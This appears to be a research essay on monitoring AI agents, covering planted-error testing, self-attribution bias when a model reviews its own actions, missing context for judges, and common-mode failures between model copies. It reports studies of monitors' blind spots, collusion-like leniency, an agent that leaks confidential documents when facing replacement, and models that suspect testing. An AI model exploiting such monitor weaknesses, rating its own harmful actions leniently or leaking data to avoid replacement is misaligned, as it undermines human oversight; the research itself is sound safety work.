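Planted errors that help people may not help an AI monitor. When people screen luggage, their expectations carry over from one suitcase to the next. A monitor that judges each action in a new conversation has no record of how many earlier actions were bad, so planting errors among them cannot change its later judgments. Planted errors could affect it only if it reads many actions in one conversation, or if its developers use the planted cases to write its instructions or train it.

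It is also unclear whether AI monitors miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small open models repeatedly use a tool that failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. When the models had to explain every failure immediately, their explanations were longest at the 5% failure rate, averaging 28 words, compared with 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. But Mao measured explanation length and the models' stated confidence, neither of which shows how often a monitor would detect an error.

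There is more direct evidence on training. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models on worked multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a statement that there was a mistake and the correct step. The researchers then tested the models on new planted errors and on errors that a model had made by itself:

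| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The planted errors appeared similar to the natural ones. For multiplication, the program that planted them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model also has to learn the situations in which its own errors arise. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were checking their own reasoning, so a much larger monitor reviewing another model's work might generalise better.

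*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training Qwen3 32B to detect false statements that researchers had planted in reviews of scientific papers. The model then found all 20 errors that human reviewers had made in a set of 1,161 real reviews. With only 20 errors, its true recall could be as low as about 86%. It also had a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, that means about 250 false alarms for 20 correct flags.

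So training on planted errors sometimes helps a model find natural ones. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) checked whether their results from planted errors held on two sets of natural ones. Reviewing three steps at a time caught 7 to 10 percentage points more natural errors than reviewing one. This matched the direction of the planted-error results, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

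Developers could settle the question for a given monitor by training one copy with planted errors and another without, then comparing the copies' recall on natural errors at the same false alarm rate. The natural errors would include kinds that the developers had never planted.

### The costs of planting

Before planting an error, someone has to confirm that the original was correct and that the planted version is wrong. If the planted case is a live action, such as deleting a branch, the system also has to stop it from running when the monitor approves it.

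Planted cases also take time to review. Becker and colleagues used one probe for every five real displays. At that ratio, a monitor reading 10,000 real actions would also read 2,000 planted ones. With a recall of 80%, it would flag 1,600 of them, compared with 278 flags from the real actions in the earlier example. Software that knows which cases are planted can remove those flags before they reach staff. But if the planted cases are meant to keep human reviewers alert, the reviewers have to see them, and 1,600 flags at ten minutes each would take about 267 hours.

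A monitor that flags work more readily will also raise more false alarms about real actions. Suppose planted errors increased its recall from 80% to 90% but tripled its false alarm rate from 2% to 6%, roughly the increase that Chen and Howe found in people. It would catch 10 more of the 100 bad actions but raise 396 more false alarms. Telling a monitor to look more closely can have a similar effect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code even with simple instructions, and that this problem became severe with more elaborate ones.

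A monitor trained on cases with fake collusion signals may also learn to flag the signals and get no better at catching bad work without them. If planted errors have distinctive wording, it may learn to flag the wording, much as an airport screener might learn to spot fake guns that are badly projected onto X-ray images. Developers can check for this by adding the same signals or wording to acceptable work and seeing whether false alarms rise.

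Finally, recent models often suspect when they are being tested, so a monitor may treat planted cases differently from real ones.

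## Reviewing in a separate conversation

The simplest way to separate a monitor from an actor is to use the same model for both and change only the conversation. A conversation consists of the user's turns and the model's turns, and the model reads all the earlier turns before it writes the next. Suppose a developer wants the model that deleted the branches to judge how risky the deletion was. The developer could ask for this review in three places:

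- in the same turn, so that the model writes the command and a risk rating in one response;
- in a later turn, so that the model issues the command and then answers a follow-up question about it;
- in a fresh context, where the engineer's request and the command both appear in the user's turn of a new conversation.

A follow-up question is easy to implement and takes little compute, because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. But it also makes the actor its own monitor.

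### How models rate their own actions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues compared the three arrangements in *Self-Attribution Bias*, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They gave the models four main kinds of task:

- Bug fixes: models wrote patches for real programming problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Software tests showed which patches worked.
- Insecure code: the researchers planted comments that posed as notes from the code's maintainers and asked for something unsafe. They kept the patches in which a model had complied, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.
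- Computer use: models rated the risk of actions in 200 scenarios, half of which involved phishing or scam emails.
- Confidential email: an agent that faced replacement could forward company documents to outsiders, and then rated what it had done.

On the bug fixes, models were much better at telling good patches from bad ones in a fresh context:

| Where the model rates its own patch | AUROC | Estimated recall at 5% false alarms |
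|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 95% |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 63% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 54% |

The recall figures are rough conversions from the AUROC that assume two equally wide bell curves, as in the earlier example of noise. If they held for the 10,000 actions in that example, moving the review from the same turn to a fresh context would catch 41 more of the 100 bad actions with no additional false alarms.

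AUROC fell because the models were kinder mainly to their bad patches, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem.

In one of the insecure-code settings, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when they reviewed it in the conversation where they had written it. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals this large were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being made to click it.

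### Why the conversation matters more than the author's name

Telling a model that it wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. The researchers showed each model the same insecure patches in a fresh context and either attributed them to that model, attributed them to another model, or didn't mention an author. A model's average ratings under these conditions usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

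The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. It often vanished when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch where the model's own work would normally appear. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, the AUROC for another model's patches in a later turn was 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples would therefore see excellent results and might choose a threshold that misses many of the model's own errors.

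In the LessWrong discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a reader asked whether the ratings changed simply because the same content appeared in the conversation twice. This comparison suggests that repetition is not the whole explanation, because another model's patch in the same format should then have had the same effect. The researchers also reported there that models showed little leniency towards their own code in a fresh context, so self-preference for familiar text probably contributed little to the result.

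Models may also have learned from their training data not to question what they have already written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's turn or in the model's own turn, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 20% in its own, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. Tsui found that the typical example in common training datasets for such models contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that did contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

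The 64.5% figure doesn't show how often models overlook their own errors in normal use, because Tsui planted the errors. When natural errors that models had left uncorrected appeared in the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The experiment also can't separate who made the error from where it appeared, because an error in the user's turn gives the model a new turn in which to respond.

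Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently reduce its self-attribution bias. The results may differ because Tsui tested whether models correct a mistake as they continue writing, which reasoning models practise heavily in training, while Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate a finished action.

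Models also tend to stick to a visible earlier answer on tasks with no safety implications, where they have no obvious strategic reason to defend it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It changed its choice in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when the researchers hid it.

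### A gain from separation without collusion

Among the measures considered so far, the bug-fix results are the strongest evidence that separation can improve an honest monitor's verdicts as well as prevent collusion. The fresh context made the models better at telling good work from bad, even though it gave them no additional evidence about the patches. In Ao and colleagues' terms, separation reduced the error that comes from using information badly. By contrast, the misleading explanations that Cai and colleagues studied mostly made judges more lenient, which a stricter threshold could largely correct.

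Collusion is an unlikely explanation for the bias. A monitor colluding with its copies should have responded when the researchers told it who had written the code, but the models barely did. Khullar and colleagues also consider the models very unlikely to be scheming, and describe the results as "collusion-like failures". An overseer who tests for leniency by changing only the stated author in a separate conversation could miss this bias.

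The size of the benefit in real use is uncertain. The tasks were simple and did not include long agent sessions in which software condenses earlier steps. Only the bug fixes had an independent test of quality. The researchers also had few natural examples of severely misaligned actions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. When models rated essays they had not written, the bias was weak and inconsistent, and some models rated an essay more harshly when the conversation presented it as theirs. However, parts of the experiment may have understated the bias. For example, the models did not generate the computer-use actions they rated.

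### Accepting a correction

A model that overlooks faults in its own work may still accept a correction from someone else. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals or including a particular word. Four mid-range models wrote drafts, and the researchers kept 85 that broke an instruction. For each draft they found one edit that, according to the program, fixed the fault without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then decided in its original conversation whether to accept the edit, and a different model decided in a fresh one.

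Models that had written the draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and models that had not written it rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected an edit to its own draft, it claimed that the edit had a flaw rather than just saying that it preferred the original.

Guey and Bougault acknowledge that, because the fresh conversation used a different model, some of the gap reflects how strict that model was. Rejection rates for the authoring models were all between 13.7% and 17.5%, but the rates for the other models ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. A strict comparison model could therefore hide an authoring model's reluctance to accept corrections.

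Even if the result is right, it doesn't contradict the findings on self-attribution bias, because the proposed edit already points to the fault and the author does not have to notice it. In the branches example, the agent might rate its own deletion as safe and still accept a monitor's suggestion to delete only the local copies. A developer could then use a fresh context to find faults and let the original agent repair them, which also avoids explaining the whole task to another agent.

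A fresh context doesn't always help a reviewer find faults. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found no reliable advantage over a single review in the original conversation.

### The cost of missing context

A fresh context also removes information that the monitor may need. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give a cost. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found no error in three attempts. When it could also read the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

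The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, used seven public datasets and varied what the judges could read. They measured

balanced accuracy = ½ × (recall + 1 − false alarm rate)

where 0.5 is guessing. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, the results for three judges were:

| What the judges read | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.565–0.587 |
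| Claim and source document | 0.775–0.795 |

The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the best result without the document was far below the worst result with it. The data-processing inequality predicts such a loss, except where the judge already has the relevant fact.

Missing context can cause false alarms as well as misses. On news summaries, the judge flagged 80% of correct sentences when it could not see the article and 31% when it could. With the article, it found slightly fewer of the wrong sentences, so all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

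Such false alarms can do damage if the actor responds to them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers after feedback from a judge that saw the user's general request but not its detailed requirements. The revised answers met 28 requirements that the originals had failed, but failed 66 that the originals had met. A coding agent could likewise spoil good work by responding to a monitor that cannot see the rules the work has to follow.

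### Relevant, irrelevant and misleading material

A monitor needs only some of what a fresh context leaves out. In a test with 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences most closely related to each claim. These made up 11% of the source, yet the judge's recall was 0.908, or 98% of its recall with the full text. But it raised more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer compared with 3.36. When the researchers removed those sentences and kept the rest, false alarms nearly tripled.

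Adding material had very different effects depending on what it was:

- Two to ten irrelevant documents alongside the right one lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points.
- A source that belonged to a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with giving no source. The right source lowered them to 7.5.
- A correct summary written by a person, alongside the original article, lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge seems to have treated true sentences as errors because that summary had left them out.
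- A correct answer helped on questions that have only one.

The summary is a warning for people who build monitors. If an overseer shows the monitor one good way to clean up branches, the monitor might flag every other safe way as a mistake. Requiring evidence works better. When the judge had to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a percentage point.

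Kumar and colleagues had committed to 83 predictions and tested 81. Only 32 met the standard set in advance, although 50 were right about the direction of the effect, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The test with 11% of the source was one of the failures, because false alarms rose. The predictions were in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when the researchers wrote them.

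These failures weaken the theory more than the main comparison. The source document helped all three judges, and in a separate breakdown it helped in all 11 collections that made up the 1,100 claims. The 11% figure is less certain because it comes from one run with one judge. All the judging tests used written answers, whereas a command may depend on several files and messages, which makes the relevant part harder to identify.

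### Actions that disappear from the record

Sometimes a monitor lacks context because of an unnoticed software fault. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, studied a program that turned 30 recorded agent runs into text for AI judges. Agents often leave the text of a message empty and put the whole action in a tool call, a structured instruction to software. The program copied the text but omitted every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps under review appeared blank.

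The researchers then restored the calls and compared the verdicts. Half of the steps were wrong and half were correct. A step counted as flagged only if the judge called it wrong twice:

| Judge | Wrong steps flagged, calls missing | Wrong steps flagged, calls restored | Correct steps flagged, calls missing | Correct steps flagged, calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
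| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

For every blank step that was wrong, Claude Opus 5 answered that it could not decide. The system counted these answers as no flag, so an overseer looking only at the totals might have thought the agents made few mistakes. Three of the other judges flagged many blank steps, right or wrong, so their recall looked good even though they could not see what the agent had done.

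The ordinary software checks did not reveal the problem. The files matched their recorded fingerprints, which shows only that nobody had changed them since the program wrote them. Xia and colleagues recommend testing the program with a message that contains only a tool call, then comparing the output with the original record. They chose this case after finding the fault, so it does not show how common such faults are.

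### What a separate monitor should receive

The monitor should see the user's request and any rules that apply to the work, in their original words. Anthropic tried giving its auto mode monitor only the agent's tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested, so Anthropic restored the user's messages. Even without the agent's prose or the tool results, the monitor caught 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers, who caught 13.6%.

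The origin of a request must also be clear to the monitor. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so a monitor that sees only the second agent's conversation may treat the task as authorised by a person. Anthropic deals with this by checking the task when the first agent delegates it, while the monitor can still compare it with what the person asked for.

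The monitor also needs the complete action, including the contents of any script that a command runs. In the branches example, a command that runs `cleanup.sh` reveals very little unless the monitor can read the script to see which branches it deletes.

Whether to include tool results depends on the kind of error. Ghafouri's judges improved greatly when they could compare an agent's commands with the hospital system's responses. Anthropic reports that its monitor did worse with tool results and the agent's prose added together, so the decline may have come from the prose. Anthropic also omits tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. A reasonable compromise is to include only results that bear on the decision, such as the date when someone last used each branch. Software or the monitor should select them from the original record, because an agent that misunderstood the task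 may also misjudge which facts matter.

The agent's own explanation is the best thing to withhold when the monitor has to decide whether the user authorised an action. The monitor has more need of it when the fault lies in the reasoning. The judges that Xu and Gao tested were over 40 percentage points less accurate at locating errors when they could not read it. If a monitor needs the explanation, the system can put it in the user's turn of a new conversation and label it as an unverified claim. This keeps the monitor from reading the explanation as its own earlier statement, but it doesn't make a mistaken explanation less persuasive.

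## Reviewing with a copy or with a different model

A fresh context keeps a monitor from reading the actor's reasoning as its own, but a copy of the actor still has the same training. Suppose that training makes the model likely to read "clean up old branches" as covering shared branches. The actor issues the deletion, and a copy that has never seen the actor's conversation approves it because it reads the request the same way. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two supposedly separate checks fail on the same case for the same reason. It can happen without the copies communicating or planning anything. Using a different model as the monitor helps if that model doesn't have the same weakness.

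### Why two copies fail on the same cases

If a model fails on 8% of cases, two separate runs will usually fail together on more than 0.64% of cases, the rate expected if their failures were independent (8% of 8%). *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why. The paper is about teams of programmers who separately write programs to the same specification, but its argument also applies to copies of an AI model.

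Let θ(x) be the chance of failing on case x. For programmers, θ(x) is the share of all the programs they might have written that would fail on x. For copies of an AI model, it is the share of runs that fail. The derivation has three steps:

1. On any one case, separate runs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen case is the average of θ(x)² over all cases, written E[θ²].
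3. By definition, the variance of θ is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the naive 0.64%. The second term depends on how much difficulty varies between cases. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all cases are equally hard.

To take an illustrative case, let the model fail 2% of the time on 90% of cases, where the request is clear, and 62% of the time on the other 10%, where the request is ambiguous. Then

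E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.08

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.62² = 0.0388

Each copy fails on 8% of cases, and both fail on 3.9%, about six times the 0.64% expected if their failures were independent. In 10,000 cases, the actor would make 800 errors, and its copy would miss 388 of them instead of 64. The monitor therefore catches about 52% of the actor's errors, even though the same model handles 92% of all cases correctly.

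Recall is so low because the actor's errors are concentrated in the hard cases, which make up 10% of all cases but 78% of its errors. A copy therefore has to catch most of the errors on cases where it is weakest itself. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly explain that when one program fails, this is evidence that the case was difficult, which raises the chance that another program fails too. At the extreme, a model whose errors are all bias and no variance fails on the same cases every time, and its copy would catch none of those errors.

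Adding more copies does not necessarily help. Eckhardt and Lee also derived the failure rate of a majority vote. In the illustrative case, a vote among three copies would fail on 6.9% of cases and a vote among five on 7.2%. As the number of copies grows, the rate approaches 10%, which is worse than a single copy's rate. Most runs are wrong on the hard cases, so a larger vote is more likely to reach the wrong verdict on them.

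### A second model with different weak spots

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method A and B has its own pattern of difficulty, and the chance that both programs fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both, and negative when one tends to do well on the cases the other finds hard. With two copies, θ_A and θ_B are identical, so the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

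Suppose that a different model also fails on 8% of cases, but that its hard 10% lies elsewhere:

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Actor fails | Actor and copy both fail | Different model fails | Actor and different model both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both models | 80% | 2% | 0.04% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard for the actor's model | 10% | 62% | 38.44% | 2% | 1.24% |
| Hard for the different model | 10% | 2% | 0.04% | 62% | 1.24% |
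| All cases | 100% | 8% | 3.88% | 8% | 0.28% |

The different model would miss only 28 of the actor's 800 errors, fewer than the 64 expected if the two models failed independently, because their failures have negative covariance. If half of the hard cases were hard for both models, joint failures would rise to about 2.1%. The gain depends on how far the hard cases overlap, which can't be determined from the models' individual failure rates.

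This calculation simplifies by treating the actor's error and the monitor's miss as the same kind of failure. A monitor reads finished work instead of redoing the task, and recognising a bad action may be easier than avoiding it. Vaid's reviewer, for example, almost never approved the cheats that workers running on the same model would copy. Recognising a bad action can also be harder than avoiding it if the actor supplies a plausible excuse.

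Littlewood and Miller's formula can treat a copy's acting and reviewing separately. Let θ_A be the chance that the actor errs on a case, and θ_B the chance that the monitor would miss the error. These differ even when the monitor is a copy of the actor, and the question is still whether the monitor is most likely to miss errors on the cases where the actor is most likely to make them. The formula leaves out false alarms, which need to be measured separately.

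### Programs that fail together

The classic test of independent failure used human programmers. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs had to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on radar data and a long list of geometric conditions. Each program was very reliable by itself, but across a million test cases, two or more failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict.

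Many engineers took this as a reason not to pay for several versions of a program. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same data also showed a benefit. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some trios were much less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular trio.

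Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running on 23 models in total, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test as in the original experiment. On a million further cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

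Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs instead computed the circle through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. This is a common-mode failure in the strict sense, since the programs failed on the same cases for the same reason. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

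Using different agents reduced the overlap in failures only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent (34 of 52) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents (87 of 158).

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The trios that failed did so about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. So voting removed the errors that only one program made, and almost all the remaining failures came from the shared mistake.

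The 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test never failed. Any three of them would therefore have made a trio with no failures, whereas about a third of all possible trios failed at least once. But nobody could have known before the test which agent to choose. The study covers only one specification. Its programs vote on answers without reading each other's work, so it shows where AI models share mistakes, not how well they would spot those mistakes.

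### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, and kept the solutions that passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, about 72% did.

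The researchers then calculated how much of the benefit of independent failures a majority vote had delivered:

share of gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected with independent failures − average reliability of its members)

Reliability here means the chance of passing every test for a problem. A single program had an average reliability of 0.88.

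| Programs in the vote | Reliability, three programs | Share of gain | Reliability, five programs | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.92 | 27% | 0.94 | 24% |
| From at least two models | 0.90 | 44% | 0.91 | 44% |

Mixing models captured more of the possible gain, but votes among programs from a single model were more reliable. This is probably because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they supplied more of the same-model groups. If so, the programs' quality mattered more than their variety. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

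The estimate of independent failures assumes that every test is equally hard, so some of the overlap must come from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described rather than from a particular mistake the models share. Separating ordinary inputs from edge cases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. But when the researchers inspected faulty programs by hand, they found that the programs often had the same underlying fault even when they failed on different tests.

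### Shared wrong answers

When two models are both wrong about a question, a monitor that works out its own answer would still notice a disagreement if their answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers match, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the public Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

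Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more on their wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. This could mean that the best models are converging on the same misconceptions, or that accurate models get only the trickiest questions wrong, where one wrong option is especially tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together.

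In code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two results are compatible because this one concerns how often models fail on the same inputs, while the other concerns which wrong answer they choose when both are wrong. Neither result supports choosing a monitor based only on who developed it.

Kim and colleagues also had one model judge the others, using its own answers as the answer key. The judge passed a wrong answer whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. A weak monitor checking a strong actor would cause false alarms in the same way.

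### Two reviews from one model or from two

Song compared the two kinds of monitor more directly. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the reviewers read 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. A copy of Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the documents in a fresh context, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models from Google. In the main comparison, reviewers saw only the document and not the request behind it:

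| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by the same model | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by the same model | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two same-model reviews, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22 points. But a single review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as the two same-model reviews, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer, whether or not it tended to miss different errors.

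The two explanations can be separated only if the mixed pair beats two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 documents where this comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The two models found partly different errors. Of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found, both reviewers found 35 and only one found the other 50. But both missed 65 errors, more than the 54 or so expected if their misses were independent. The theory predicts this pattern for two models whose hard cases partly overlap.

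Whether the same model or GPT-5.4 reviewed better depended on the kind of document. Song scored reviews by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that were correct. The same model scored 40.7 on code, compared with 29.8 for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 led on tutorials by 40.7 to 24.5. Each comparison used ten documents, and Song did not test the differences for significance.

There are several problems with the data:

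- The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output from the model, so nobody can check them against what it wrote.
- The first of three same-model runs, which the table uses, found 56 errors, while the others found 37 and 29. Depending on the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% and same-model pairs 30% to 43%.
- A program decided which planted errors a review had found, and Song did not check its decisions by hand. It could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the error.
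- The program searched for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of their correct findings.
- GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding agent that could read files, and there is no record of which files it could reach. None of its findings mentions the answer file.

The language problem and the possible access to files would both exaggerate the advantage of the mixed pair, while the planted errors could make it look smaller. The model that wrote the documents did not make these errors itself, so they would not necessarily fall where it is weakest. A copy might be worse at catching the model's natural mistakes, and a different model would then have more to add.

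### Different methods as well as different models

A second model may add less variety than a person would. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each from a different company. When criticisms from two different AI models were paired, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two people. Agreeing on a real fault isn't a flaw in a reviewer, and the AI reviewers had the same instructions and a limit of five criticisms each, which may have pushed them towards the same points. Still, the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that people had raised. One alone raised 27%, so three independent reviewers would have raised about 61%.

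Littlewood and Miller's theory concerns differences in method, and these can be larger than differences between models. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in recent scientific papers and compared twelve AI reviewing systems. One system, Skepthical, always retrieved the cited papers before checking a citation. Another, Claude Code with detailed instructions, wrote short programs to check the numbers. On the 15 astrophysics papers, the results for these two kinds of error were:

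| Reviewer | Citation errors found | Numerical errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% |

Within each kind of error, the two systems' successes were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04, where 1 would mean they found exactly the same errors). The overall correlation was 0.27. Skepthical uses models from three companies, so the two systems differ in their models as well as their methods. But the difference in models alone can't easily explain the citation result, because Claude Code could also have retrieved the cited papers and never did.

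For the branches example, this suggests a monitor that looks up who last used each branch, rather than a second model that reads the same command and guesses what the engineer meant. The lookup also adds evidence that isn't in the command.

### How a weaker reviewer cancels the gain

A different model helps only if it misses fewer of the actor's errors than a copy would. In the illustrative case, the copy misses 48.5% of them. A weaker model that finds different cases hard might miss 50% of errors on its easier cases and 90% on its hard ones. It would then miss 51% of the actor's errors, slightly more than the copy. If the two models find the same cases hard, a monitor can be much less weak than this and still do worse than the copy. For example, a monitor that misses 5% of errors on the easy cases and 70% on the hard ones would miss 55% of the actor's errors.

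Real models can differ widely in their ability to find errors. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%, all with the same one-sentence request for a review. On machine learning papers, the figures were 63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1%. A developer who replaced Claude with Gemini under that prompt would lose most of the monitor's recall, even if Gemini caught errors that Claude missed.

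Part of that weakness came from the prompt. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's recall to 37.3% on astrophysics and 51.1% on machine learning. Claude improved as well, to 53.3% and 72.2%, and stayed ahead. Developers should therefore compare monitors using the instructions the monitors will have in deployment.

Song's weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 20% of the planted errors on average when it could read both the document and the original request, compared with 27% for a copy of the author that saw only the document. The reviewers from other companies also sometimes claimed that a feature or tool did not exist when they merely seemed not to know of it, a mistake that a copy should rarely make. By a rough keyword count, such claims made up at least 136 of their 1,995 false alarms.

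A weak reviewer can still be useful alongside a copy, because it may catch errors the copy misses, but it also adds false alarms. A fair comparison sets the copy alone and the pair to the same false alarm rate, and tests them on errors that the actor made by itself. As Littlewood and colleagues say of software, multiplying two failure rates doesn't show how reliable a pair is, so developers have to test the pair together.

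### What a different model changes about collusion

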